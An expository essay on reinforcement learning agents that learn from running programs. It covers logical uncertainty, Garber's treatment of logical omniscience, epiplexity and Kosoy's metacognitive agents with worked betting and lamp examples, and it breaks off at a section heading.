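# Reinforcement learning agents that learn from their own computations

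## Background: why running a program can teach an agent something

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. The standard theory assumes that the agent learns only by acting and observing what happens in the world outside it, and that thinking takes no time or resources. A real agent has limited computing power, so it has not worked out everything that follows from what it knows, such as whether a certain 600-digit number is prime or what a given piece of code prints. Uncertainty about facts like these, which logic or computation already determines, is usually called logical uncertainty. An agent can reduce it by running a program and looking at the output, much as it reduces its uncertainty about the weather by looking out of the window.

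Several lines of research try to develop a theory of learning in which computation is a source of evidence. Vanessa Kosoy's metacognitive agents (she first called the idea Turing reinforcement learning) are reinforcement learners with a computer attached. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Unlike logical induction, Kosoy's approach uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, but both have to overcome an old problem about probability and logic.

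### The reinforcement learning setting

At each time step, an agent picks an action from a finite set and then receives an observation from another finite set. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy is a function that takes a history and returns a probability distribution over the next action. An environment is a function that takes a history and the next action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. The probability of any history is the product of the probabilities that the policy assigns to each action and the environment assigns to each observation.

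What the agent wants enters as a reward, a number attached to each step. If the agent acts forever, the plain sum of rewards may be infinite, so theorists weight the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, and multiply the total by $1-\gamma$. Rewards between 0 and 1 then give a total between 0 and 1, and a $\gamma$ close to 1 describes a patient agent. (The tutorial *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* sets all this out with losses in place of rewards, which only flips the signs.)

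An environment may depend on the whole history in any way. Much of the theory covers a simpler case, the Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the current state, and the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. A bandit is simpler still because it has, in effect, only one state. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player chooses a machine, and the payout depends on that choice and not on anything earlier.

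The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a set of hypotheses, each a possible environment, and perhaps a prior, which gives the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior as observations arrive. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected reward averaged over the hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

How well has such an agent learned? The usual yardstick is regret, the reward an agent loses by comparison with a stated benchmark policy. In the basic theory the benchmark is the best policy for the true environment $\mu$, so the regret of a policy $\pi$ is

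$$\max_{\pi'} E_{\mu,\pi'}[U] - E_{\mu,\pi}[U],$$

where $U$ is total reward. The tutorial's running example is a bird that steps on levers, some of which release seeds more often than others. Give the bird two levers and 100 steps, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that lever A releases a seed with probability 0.7 and lever B with probability 0.4. A bird that knew this would step on A every time and expect 70 seeds. A bird that chooses at random expects 55, so its regret is 15. A more sensible bird tries each lever ten times and then stays with whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie. Its ten trials of B cost it 10 × 0.3 = 3 seeds. With probability about 0.086 the trials mislead it, and it then spends the other 80 steps on B, which costs 24 seeds. Its regret comes to 3 + 0.086 × 24, or about 5.1.

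With longer trials, this bird would lose more reward at the start but make the wrong choice less often. A bird with no fixed horizon can do better by stepping mostly on the lever with the best record and trying the others at a slowly decreasing rate. Its average regret per step then goes to zero, whatever the true probabilities are. A class of environments is learnable if some family of policies, one for each $\gamma$, has regret that goes to zero in every environment in the class as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Bayesian regret is the regret averaged over the prior.

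These guarantees hold when learning is realizable, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. When no hypothesis describes the environment exactly, learning is nonrealizable and the guarantees can fail badly. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example. An agent has a good action and a bad one, and its choice doesn't affect the observations. All its hypotheses are bandits. One possible policy plays the bad action for as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, then switches permanently to the good action when the pattern first breaks. A long alternation is very improbable in any bandit, so this policy has tiny regret on every hypothesis. But if the observations really do alternate forever, the policy always plays the bad action. Widening the class to include simple machines that alternate doesn't remove the problem,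 because a policy can then have the same flaw for some other orderly sequence, such as one that marks the square-free numbers (those not divisible by any square above 1).

The essay concedes that this policy is artificial. Still, no agent can expect its hypotheses to include the exact truth, if only because the world contains the agent and is larger than it. The problem is worse with programs, because a hypothesis that correctly predicted every program's output would have to do the work of running the programs, and an agent with limited computing power could not use it.

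### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory leaves no room for an agent to be unsure of a program's output. The classic argument that degrees of belief should be probabilities is based on betting. A person's beliefs are coherent if acting on them would never lead the person to accept a series of bets that loses money in every possible state of the world, and coherent beliefs provably obey the laws of probability. A logical truth holds in every possible state of the world, so anyone who gives it a probability below 1 is prepared to bet against it at some odds and would lose that bet in every state. Coherence therefore seems to require probability 1 for every logical truth, including those nobody has yet proved. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience.

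Programs fall under it directly. If a program halts, a step-by-step record of its run is a proof that it outputs whatever it does output. A coherent agent must therefore assign probability 0 or 1 to "this program outputs 1" before running it. Running it afterwards changes nothing, since by Bayes' rule

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h)\,P(e \mid h)}{P(e)},$$

and if $P(e)=1$ then $P(e \mid h)=1$ as well, and the right-hand side is just $P(h)$. For an agent like this no computation is ever news.

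Even as an idealization, the assumption that an agent already knows every program's output doesn't suit this area of reinforcement learning, because such an agent would learn nothing by running a program. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), also thought it absurd as an account of rationality. He argued that it is no more irrational to be ignorant of the least prime above one million than of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

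### Information for an observer with a time limit

Standard measures of information ignore how much computation it takes to get an answer, so they appear to support the omniscient view. Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to communicate a draw from a random source, is zero for the output of a deterministic program on a known input, because that output is not random. Applying a deterministic function $f$ to random data $X$ cannot add entropy either: $H(f(X)) \le H(X)$. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, obeys a similar bound: $K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$ for some constant $c$. For example, the product of two very large primes completely determines the two factors, so by Shannon's measure the factors carry no further information, even though they are very hard to find.

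Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the paradox to a hidden assumption: both measures describe an observer with unlimited computing power. They put a limit on it. Take all the programs $P$ that can compute a probability distribution over the data (and sample from it) within $T$ steps, and choose the one, $P^*$, that minimizes

$$|P| + E[\log 1/P(X)].$$

$|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. For the program $P^*$ that minimizes the total, the encoding term is the time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$, which measures how much of the data still looks random to this observer. The length $|P^*|$ is the epiplexity $S_T(X)$, which measures how much structure the observer can extract.

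Under this definition, a deterministic computation can create information. The proof uses pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch $k$ random bits into a longer string of $n$ bits that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from noise. (Cryptographers believe that such programs exist, but nobody has proved it.) The Shannon entropy of the output is still only $k$. But Finzi and colleagues show that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the entropy rises by more than $n-k-n\varepsilon(k)-c$, where $\varepsilon(k)$ is the negligible edge that a test may have over guessing. Almost every bit the generator adds is therefore unpredictable to that observer, but the output's epiplexity stays close to a constant, so it contains little structure to learn.

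Some computations produce output that a model can learn from. Finzi and colleagues showed this with elementary cellular automata, rows of 0s and 1s in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row that results from a random starting row of 64 cells after 48 updates. They compared three rules, all tiny programs that take the same amount of computation to run. With rule 15, the models converged fast, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. With rule 30, the models made no progress, entropy was at its maximum, and there was no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more and more structure.

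For an agent with a computer those differences matter a good deal. It can soon predict a rule-15 kind of program without running it. If it faces something like rule 30, it must run the program every time, and a thousand past outputs do not help with the next one. With something like rule 54 each run also makes the agent slightly better at guessing. (These are findings about particular networks with particular budgets. That the models failed on rule 30 does not prove that no shortcut exists.)

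However, epiplexity does not determine what an agent should believe about the program in front of it. It is defined for random variables, and a single fixed output has almost no time-bounded entropy because a model can simply contain the answer. The measure fits better when the programs vary and the observer has to predict the output $Y$ from the program $X$. Finzi and colleagues give a conditional version for this case and use it in their automaton experiment. Even then, $P^*$ is the best model for the true distribution, and an agent starts out knowing neither. It needs its own probabilities for outputs it has not seen, which logical omniscience seems to rule out.

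### Good, Hacking and Garber

Statisticians and philosophers had been working on that prohibition since the middle of the twentieth century. I. J. Good suggested that a person's probabilities may change through thought alone, with no new observation. He called this evolving probability, and later dynamic probability, and a 1977 paper connected it with computer chess. Chess is a good example because the position determines who wins with best play, but a player who searches further changes the probability they assign to winning without changing the position.

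Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) discusses a puzzle raised by the statistician Leonard Savage. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed judging coherence by what the person knows, so that accepting a bet that must lose is irrational only if the person was in a position to see that it must. Someone who has not computed the digit may then have a credence of one tenth in each possibility.

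Garber took up the question through an example from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour had pointed out that a Bayesian cannot explain why this counted as evidence. The anomaly $e$ was already known, so $P(e)=1$, and by the calculation above $e$ could not raise the probability of the new theory $h$. But it plainly did raise Einstein's confidence. Garber's answer was that Einstein learned that $h$ entails $e$. This is a mathematical fact, which a logically omniscient Einstein would have known as soon as he thought of $h$.

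A theory of belief then has to allow for learning such a fact. Garber found Good's approach inadequate. As he reads it, a person who discovers that $h$ entails $e$ must set $P(e \mid h)$ to 1 and restore coherence among their other beliefs as best they can. This doesn't determine whether $P(h)$ rises, falls or stays the same. The problem is worse in the Einstein case, where $P(e \mid h)$ was already 1, so nothing has to change.

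Garber proposes treating the discovery that h entails e as ordinary evidence and applying Bayes' rule to it. This requires "h entails e" to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which Garber makes possible by reinterpreting the "possible states of the world" in the definition of coherence. A scientist working on a problem uses a short list of hypotheses, evidence sentences and claims about what entails what, since nobody reasons in a language that can express all of science and mathematics. Garber treats each sentence on the list, including "h entails e", as a unit with no inner structure, and the possible states are all the ways of marking these units true or false. Because "h entails e" is false in some of these states, a bet against it no longer loses in every state, so coherence permits any probability for it.

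Garber added one condition to give the word "entails" some content. A state in which $h$ is true and $h$ entails $e$, but $e$ is false, must have probability 0. He then proved that with $e$ certain, and for any starting values of $P(h)$ and $P(h \text{ entails } e)$ strictly between 0 and 1, there are coherent beliefs on which the discovery raises $h$ (setting aside a few degenerate choices of $h$ and $e$). In his numerical example, $e$ is certain and the remaining probabilities are these:

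| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Before the discovery, $P(h) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$. Afterwards, only the left column remains possible, so $P(h)$ rises to $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. The agent can handle the sentence "this program outputs 1" in the same way. It treats the sentence as a single unit, assigns it a probability, and updates by Bayes' rule once the program has run.

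I find no fault in the mathematics is what a critic could grant here while still wanting more from the result.

The theorem shows that suitable beliefs exist, but Garber acknowledges that under other beliefs the same discovery lowers $P(h)$ or leaves it unchanged. Confidence in $h$ rises exactly when "h entails e" is more probable if $h$ is true than if it is false (in the table, 0.75 against about 0.17). Garber looked for an illuminating account of when that should be the case and could not find one. His reasoner must also still recognize every tautology built from the units on the list, which is itself a heavy computation when the list is long. The proposal also leaves out the effort of making the discovery, which was the point of Savage's puzzle.

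### A bet on the output of a program

This invented example includes a fee for running a program, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. In each round, the agent sees the code of a program that outputs either 0 or 1. It can take 0.5 for certain, or bet and receive 1 if the output is 1 and nothing if the output is 0. Before choosing, it may run the program for a fee of 0.05.

Suppose the agent's credence that the program outputs 1 is 0.6. The safe option is worth 0.5 and betting unseen is worth 0.60. If the agent runs the program first, it will bet on seeing a 1 and take the safe 0.5 on seeing a 0, so it expects

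$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 - 0.05 = 0.75.$$

Running the program is worth the fee here because the output might change what the agent does. A logically omniscient agent would have a credence of 0 or 1 from the start, so it would collect 0.5 or 1 without running the program, and would get 0.05 less if it ran it.

The agents can also be compared by their regret, which is how much less they earn per round, on average, than a policy that knows every program's output without running it. If six in ten programs output 1, that policy earns an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 a round. The agent that always takes the safe option has a regret of 0.30 a round, the agent that always bets unseen has 0.20, and the one that always runs the program first has 0.05, which is the fee. To get below 0.05, an agent has to learn from earlier outputs. If half of the programs belong to a family that behaves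 like rule 15, and the agent has learned to predict that family without error, it pays the fee only on the other half and its regret falls to 0.025 a round.

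## Connecting the agent to a computer

The rules of the betting game let the agent run only the program it is betting on. In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy proposed a more general setup, in which a reinforcement learner is connected to a computer. The learner can send the computer any program, and the computer runs it for some finite time and returns the output. The idea came from an online discussion with Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of rational agents, about whether advanced agents have to use logic. Kosoy called it half-baked at the time.

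The learner's prior already reflects the fact that the same program always returns the same output. Kosoy would let the designer add some knowledge of how programs work, such as the rule that a program which runs Q and flips the result outputs 1 exactly when Q outputs 0. But she doubts that the designer can add much. A prior that reflected every theorem about programs provable from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, would make the algorithm hopelessly slow. So the agent starts out unable to exclude many mathematically false assignments of outputs to programs (the counterpossible worlds of the next section).

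The agent's hypotheses about the world can now mention programs. For example, the agent can hold the short hypothesis "This lamp lights up whenever program P outputs 1" without any idea what P outputs. This hypothesis is an incomplete model, meaning that it describes some regularities of its subject and leaves the rest open. Here it leaves open what P does and everything about the world except the lamp.

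Naming a program in this way eases the problem of nonrealizable learning. An agent with limited computing power can't use a hypothesis that requires computing the whole world at every step, but it can use one that names a program. Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research, that if the world is computable, then some simple hypothesis of the form "the world behaves like program P" describes it exactly. However, the agent still doesn't know P's outputs, and it faces the same problem in learning them.

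### Two interfaces

Formally, the agent's set of actions and its set of observations each split in two:

$$A = A_0 \times A_1, \qquad O = O_0 \times O_1.$$

At every step the agent picks a pair $(a_0, a_1)$. The action $a_0$ affects the world, and $a_1$ is an instruction to the computer, such as "run this program for ten seconds" or "do nothing". The agent then receives a pair $(o_0, o_1)$, where $o_0$ is what it observes in the world and $o_1$ is the program's output, or a notice that the program has not finished. $A_0$ and $O_0$ make up the external interface, $A_1$ and $O_1$ the internal one. (The sets are finite and there are infinitely many programs, so $A_1$ can't contain every program as a single action. One way round this is to have the agent type long programs in over several steps.)

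A round of the betting example might take two steps. In the first, the agent does nothing in the world and has the computer run the program. The output, say 1, arrives through $O_1$, and the agent pays the fee of 0.05. In the second step, the agent bets, and its winnings arrive through $O_0$. During this step it can also have the computer run another program that it expects to meet later. Even without an explicit fee, a slow program has a drawback, since the world keeps changing while it runs.

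Formally, this is still an agent in an environment, and the computer is part of the environment. But the agent knows in advance that the computer always gives the same output for the same program, and those programs also appear in its hypotheses about the rest of the environment. An output can therefore change what the agent expects of the world. The agent is updating on the output as it would on any other evidence, but an observer who saw only the external interface would see its beliefs change without any new observation, like those of I. J. Good's chess player with an evolving probability.

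In September 2019 Kosoy settled on the name "Turing reinforcement learning" because the learner is connected to a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. She later decided that the name was wrong because, as she explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, "reinforcement learning" assumes that the agent can learn its environment, which requires an environment without traps. A trap is an irreversible transition to a state from which the agent cannot regain lost reward. Suppose one of two levers locks the bird in an empty cage forever, and the bird can't tell which until it steps on one. Then no policy has low regret in both cases. The real world contains traps and Kosoy wanted her agents to cope with them, so she now calls them metacognitive agents. The new name also reflects her interest in agents that improve their own thinking, and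 she speculates that the same model might describe conscious reasoning in people.

### Differences from ordinary reinforcement learning

The table compares a metacognitive agent with a standard learner in a fixed environment.

| | Standard learner | Metacognitive agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns | How the world responds to its actions | Also what programs output, and which programs the world behaves like |
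| Asking the same question twice | May give a different answer | Gives the same answer, if the question is a program |
| Learning before acting | Only by watching | Also by running programs |
| Cost of a sample | A step in the world, plus any reward lost by trying a worse action | Computing time, if the sample is a run of a program |
| Who allots computing power | The designer, in advance | The agent, as it goes along |

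The bird has to step on a lever many times because each step is a noisy sample of the same unknown probability. The agent, however, learns nothing from running a program a second time, unless the first run hit its time limit and a longer one might finish. If the agent learned only about the programs it had run, it would have a list of answers that was useful only when one of those programs came up again. To learn more from its runs, it has to generalize to programs it hasn't run, as it did with the rule-15 family in the betting example.

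Learning from computation is also less risky than learning by acting in the world. The bird loses seeds, on average, when it tries the worse lever, whereas running a program uses the same resources whatever the output. The agent can also run the program when it has no decision to make. Kosoy further assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm. But the agent can't learn which world it is in by computation alone. It can practise chess endgames before its first game, but it needs some experience of the world to know that chess is worth practising.

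In 2019, Kosoy stressed that a metacognitive agent has the advantage of being able to manage its computing power. In standard reinforcement learning, the designer has to leave out of the prior any hypothesis that takes too long to evaluate. If the agent has one second per step, that excludes any hypothesis that takes a minute to make a prediction, even if the agent sits idle all night. A metacognitive agent can keep such a hypothesis by naming the slow program and running it when the prediction matters. In logical induction, the reasoner has no such choice because it learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which Kosoy thinks is bound to be astronomically inefficient.

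She therefore expected a metacognitive agent to satisfy stronger guarantees than a standard learner with the same resources. She had not worked out the details in 2019, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still presents the subject as a research direction with several possible starting points.

### Planning from simulated experience

Reinforcement learners learned from computation long before 2019. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton designed around 1990, the agent builds a model of its environment from experience. Between real steps, it picks a state it has visited and an action, uses the model to generate what would happen next, and updates its estimate of the action's value as if this had really happened. Tree search looks ahead from the current position through possible moves and replies, then works back from the outcomes to choose a move. In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game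 and learns from the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, became stronger than any human player by combining self-play with tree search.

Like Kosoy's proposal, these methods replace samples from the world that are hard to get with samples that a computer can easily generate, and they let an agent improve before it acts. AlphaZero even learns to predict the results of a computation. Its neural network trains on the outcomes of its own searches to predict which moves a search will select, and the next search starts from the improved predictions.

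However, the designer chose the computation in each of these systems. AlphaZero can't decide to spend an hour looking for a faster way to compute the answers its search gives, or to work on a different problem that might come up tomorrow. A Dyna agent also has no beliefs about its computations separate from its beliefs about the world. It treats a simulated step like a real one, so if its model is wrong, more simulation only entrenches the mistake. When a metacognitive agent runs a program P, it learns something true about P whether or not the world behaves like P, so it can doubt that P matches the world and still keep what it learned about P.

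### Learning a fast program in spare time

Kosoy's main argument for the design relies on this separation. Suppose that a short, slow program $P_1$ and a long, fast program $P_2$ compute the same function. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that some part of the world behaves like $P_1$, and $H_2$ the hypothesis that it behaves like $P_2$. Both are true. $H_1$ is simple, so the agent can learn it from a few observations, but the agent has trouble exploiting it because $P_1$ takes so long to run. $H_2$ is easy to exploit, but it is so complex that the agent would need very many observations to learn it.

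A variant of the betting example, with invented numbers, illustrates the rough sizes involved. Once a day a screen shows a number $x$, and shortly afterwards a lamp either lights up or stays dark. Before the lamp's outcome is known, the agent makes the usual choice between the safe 0.5 and a bet, here on the lamp. The lamp lights exactly when $P_1(x)=1$, which happens on six days in ten. Each second of computing during the round reduces the agent's reward by 0.002, while computing at other times doesn't reduce it.

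| | $P_1$ | $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Time for one run | 90 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Fee for a run during the round | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Average daily reward from running it, then choosing | 0.62 | 0.799 |
| Days of watching the lamp to learn the hypothesis | about 110 | about 5,010 |

As before, perfect foresight earns 0.80, and each reward is that amount minus the fee. Betting without foresight still earns 0.60, so an agent that knows only $H_1$ earns just 0.02 more a day.

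To get the number of days, suppose the prior gives a hypothesis of $n$ bits a probability of about $2^{-n}$, and each day's lamp rules out half of the remaining wrong hypotheses. After $n+10$ days, the wrong hypotheses that are left have a combined weight of at most $2^{-(n+10)}$. The true hypothesis still has its original weight of $2^{-n}$, so it is about a thousand times as probable as all the wrong ones combined.

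A standard learner that must predict within a second can't have $H_1$ among its hypotheses. It has to learn $H_2$ by watching the lamp, which takes nearly 14 years at one observation a day.

The metacognitive agent learns $H_1$ in 110 days and then studies $P_1$ in its spare time. It runs $P_1$ on numbers it chooses and looks for a faster program with the same outputs. Kosoy writes $M$ for the hypothesis that $H_1 = H_2$, which here means that $P_1$ and $P_2$ compute the same function. $M$ is about as complex as $P_2$, so the agent needs about 5,010 samples to learn it. Each sample is a 90-second run of $P_1$, so collecting them all takes about 125 hours. By about day 116 the agent knows $H_1$ and $M$, which together guarantee the payoff of $H_2$, and it earns 0.799 a day from then on. If the standard learner bets unseen until it has learned $H_2$, it falls behind by roughly 970 units of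 reward over that time.

$M$ on its own would have been useless, because it is pure mathematics and has nothing to do with the lamp. The agent benefits because it can learn the physical part of its knowledge from one source and the mathematical part from the other, with each part needing its own number of samples. Kosoy hopes to turn this into a formal requirement that counts the two kinds of samples separately.

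The argument counts samples but ignores the computation needed for the search. About 5,000 outputs may be enough to distinguish $P_2$ from the other programs of its length, but there are about $2^{5000}$ of those, too many for any computer to check. The agent needs a class of programs that is rich enough to contain something like $P_2$ and structured enough to search efficiently. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists finding such a class as an open problem. Kosoy thinks some classes are already ruled out, such as all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time limit. Finite automata, which are simple machines with a limited number of internal states, are easier to learn. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton after a reasonable number of queries if they can run it on inputs of their choice and get a counterexample whenever they propose a wrong automaton. An agent with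 a computer can run the automaton on chosen inputs, but it needs a substitute for the counterexamples, such as testing its current guess on random inputs.

However many times $P_1$ and $P_2$ have agreed in tests, they may still differ on an input the agent hasn't tried. If the agent practised on small numbers and the screen starts to show large ones, it could lose money while still confident that the programs agree. A proof that they agree on every input would remove that risk, so the agent may seem to need logic after all.

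### Whether the agent needs formal logic

Demski approached this question by noting that many learning agents aim for reward but judge their hypotheses by how well they predict observations, which is a different task. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent instead keeps the strategies that have produced the most reward, and a strategy can build a model of the world internally if one would help. Demski still thinks a theory of intelligence is missing something if it doesn't account for prediction, because an agent can learn a great deal by watching before it has to act, and it gets much more feedback on its predictions than on its actions.

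He sees a similar role for logic. An agent that can learn by watching before it acts should also be able to learn by reasoning before it observes, for instance by making up mathematical puzzles and practising on them. When an agent picks up a game like chess quickly, he suspects that it has learned from imagined games. He doesn't think the agent should limit itself to puzzles that are sure to have a computable answer. No algorithm can separate all the programs that halt from those that don't, so any safe selection would exclude some puzzles worth practising on. Reasoning about statements in general is then a small extension of running programs.

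Kosoy disagreed with the method. She prefers to specify what an agent should achieve, usually a regret bound, and then accept whatever mechanism achieves it. Prediction is justified on these grounds. Although a regret bound refers only to reward, the algorithms she uses to prove such bounds rely on posterior sampling, which means that they draw a model of the environment at random from the posterior and act as if it were true. She knew of no comparable result for logic. Nor does the agent need logic to deal with programs that never halt, because it will not run any program for more than a short time. Logic could still help it prove theorems about programs that it can't run, but she doubted that this would be both tractable and better than a simpler approach without logic.

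Demski replied that he meant an agent could test ways of reasoning on programs it can run, then apply the ones that work to programs it can't run. Proving theorems about such programs was not his point. Kosoy agreed that Demski's idea has merit, and she accommodates it with the argument about $H_1$, $H_2$ and $M$. The agent in that argument reasons before it observes, as Demski wanted, and all its mathematical knowledge comes from running programs.

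Chess is a harder case. The rules are short, and a short program can in principle find the best move by searching every continuation to the end of the game. Skilled play resembles a long, fast program that gives nearly the same answers. But Kosoy's argument assumes that $P_1$ is expensive without being prohibitively so, and nobody can run an exhaustive search from the opening position. The agent would have to do its practice on endgames, where the search finishes, and hope that what it learns carries over to earlier positions. That hope is reasonable only if good play in the opening has a structure in common with good play in the endgame, which running programs cannot guarantee. (It isn't obvious that logic could guarantee it either.)

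The two also discussed agents that can read each other's source code. Demski wants a theory that explains why a single game between such agents resembles a long series of games, in which cooperation is easier to sustain. Kosoy considers one approach, in which the agents prove theorems about each other, poorly motivated. She would rather study a population of learners who meet in pairs, see each other's code and learn from experience how to reason about it. She also sketched a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which programs cooperate by simulation alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Kosoy's version, each player submits a program that receives the other's code as input and must always have an answer ready. At every step, the game has a small probability $\epsilon$ of ending,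 and the answers at that point count.

In this game a program can start with "cooperate", simulate its opponent, and copy the simulation's answer. Two such programs cooperate without proving anything about each other. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Suppose also that $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the simulation takes ten steps. Against the copying program, a program that always defects gets 5 if the game ends within the first ten steps, which has a probability of about 0.10, and 1 otherwise. Its average is about 1.4, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. Kosoy observes that when $\epsilon$ is small enough, both players using the copying program is a Nash equilibrium, so neither can gain by switching to a different program alone.

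In a later discussion, Kosoy asked Demski for a toy scenario in which an agent of her kind would fail because it did not "respect logic", which for Demski means roughly that it gives probability 1 to any statement with a short enough proof. He said he didn't think he could produce one and did not want to claim that such an agent was defective. Kosoy therefore has the stronger argument about what an agent needs in order to earn reward, at least until somebody finds such a scenario. Her case would be much stronger with a proved regret bound for an agent that learns something like $M$.

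Demski also expects a highly capable agent to reason logically internally, whatever algorithm produced it, and he thinks a theory that guarantees good results without representing this reasoning explains less. People can often judge how likely an unproved mathematical statement is to be true, and he wants to know what it means to do that well. Logical induction gave him an answer, though it is far too slow to be how people do it.

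An agent with a computer could also acquire formal logic without having it built in, by running a proof checker. Suppose the agent has run the checker many times, and each time it accepted a proof about a program's output, the program behaved accordingly. The agent then has the same kind of reason to trust the checker as to trust any other regularity, and a single accepted proof that $P_1$ and $P_2$ always agree could spare it the 125 hours of testing. Demski asked whether a metacognitive agent could imitate any more sophisticated reasoner in this way, by running it as a program and adopting hypotheses that assume its outputs are correct. Kosoy was fairly sure that it could. An agent that had only such black boxes would need too many samples and too much computation, so she would use them as components of hypotheses that also have some structure of their own.

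## Stating beliefs about what programs output

To act on a hypothesis such as "This lamp lights up whenever program P outputs 1", the agent also needs beliefs about P and many other programs it has never run. Kosoy's agent considers every way of assigning outputs to programs, much as Garber's scientist considers every way of marking a short list of sentences true or false.

Suppose each program outputs a single bit. A counterpossible world is then a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every program, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all such functions that pass the agent's checks, which take little compute. One member of $\Gamma$, which Kosoy writes $\Upsilon^*$, assigns every program its actual output. The agent's beliefs about programs are beliefs about which member of $\Gamma$ is $\Upsilon^*$. Programs that never halt need a third value, and Kosoy also allows outputs much richer than bits.

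### How much coherence to build in

Kosoy calls the members of $\Gamma$ "weakly consistent" and lets the designer decide which conditions they have to meet. For example, a program Q could be followed by nine more programs, each of which runs the one before it and flips the result. Without any conditions, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to assign outputs to the ten programs. If the agent spreads its credence evenly over them, it treats the outputs as independent, and after running nine of the programs it still gives each possible output of the tenth a probability of one half. If the designer requires a program that flips another's result to have the opposite output, only two assignments remain, and running any one program determines all ten outputs. An agent without this condition could still learn the flip rule as a hypothesis, but it would need samples to learn something its designer could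 have built in.

Enforcing more conditions soon takes a lot of computation. Suppose the designer also includes the rule that a program which combines the outputs of two others with "and" outputs 1 only if both of them do. Either rule is easy to check on a single program, but a large program might combine the outputs of 300 unknown programs through thousands of flips and ands. If the agent runs it and sees a 1, it has to discard every assignment of outputs to the 300 programs that would have produced a 0. Finding even one remaining assignment is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. As a compromise, the agent can use the rules only to infer a program's output from parts whose outputs it has already seen.

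If the conditions include every mathematical truth, $\Gamma$ has a single member and the agent is logically omniscient again. Kosoy asks that the conditions be weak enough for learning to stay tractable, so they must not single out $\Upsilon^*$.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses lambda terms as its example. These are programs in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language from the 1930s in which everything is a function. The term $\lambda x.x$ takes an input and returns it. The term $\lambda x.\lambda y.x$ takes two inputs, one after the other, and returns the first, while $\lambda x.\lambda y.y$ returns the second. To run a term, the computer substitutes the input for the variable and drops the $\lambda$. This rule is enough to express any program. For example, let $T = \lambda x.\lambda y.x$ stand for 1 and $F = \lambda x.\lambda y.y$ stand for 0. Then $N = \lambda b.\,b\,F\,T$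 flips a bit, because $N\,T$ turns into $T\,F\,T$, and $T$ returns the first of its two inputs, which is $F$.

Two terms are β-equivalent if substitution steps, taken forwards or backwards, lead from one to the other. $N\,T$ and $F$ are equivalent in this sense. The question "Does program P output 1?" becomes "Is P equivalent to $T$?", so a single relation covers everything the agent could want to know about outputs. Writing $\Lambda$ for the set of all lambda terms, Kosoy takes

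$$\Gamma = 2^{\Lambda \times \Lambda},$$

the set of all tables that have a row and a column for every term and a yes or no in every cell.

This is the loosest possible choice. It includes tables in which P is equivalent to Q and Q to R, but P is not equivalent to R. A designer could exclude those tables by requiring equivalence to be transitive. Three terms form three pairs, so there are eight ways to mark the pairs as equivalent or not, and five of them are transitive. The designer could also treat terms that differ only in the names of their bound variables, such as $\lambda x.x$ and $\lambda y.y$, as the same term.

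### Why no usable hypothesis contains the truth

No algorithm can decide for every pair of lambda terms whether they are equivalent, so no program can fill in the true table. Probabilistic hypotheses face the same obstacle. Suppose a hypothesis $H$ is an algorithm that takes any program and computes a probability that it outputs 1. Then a program D can compute the probability $H$ gives to D itself (a program can obtain its own code by a standard trick), and output 1 if this probability is below one half, and 0 otherwise. $H$ therefore gives D's true output a probability of at most one half. Adding unused lines of code to D produces infinitely many programs on which $H$ is no better than a coin toss, even though anyone could predict each program's output by first running $H$ on it.

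More computing power doesn't help, because the construction works for any algorithm $H$. Learning about programs is therefore always nonrealizable, while learning about the world can be realizable, depending on the world.

An agent may also want to predict what its own code will output, particularly if it is trying to improve itself. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself, because trying to build one leads to a kind of infinite loop.

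### Incomplete models as sets of distributions

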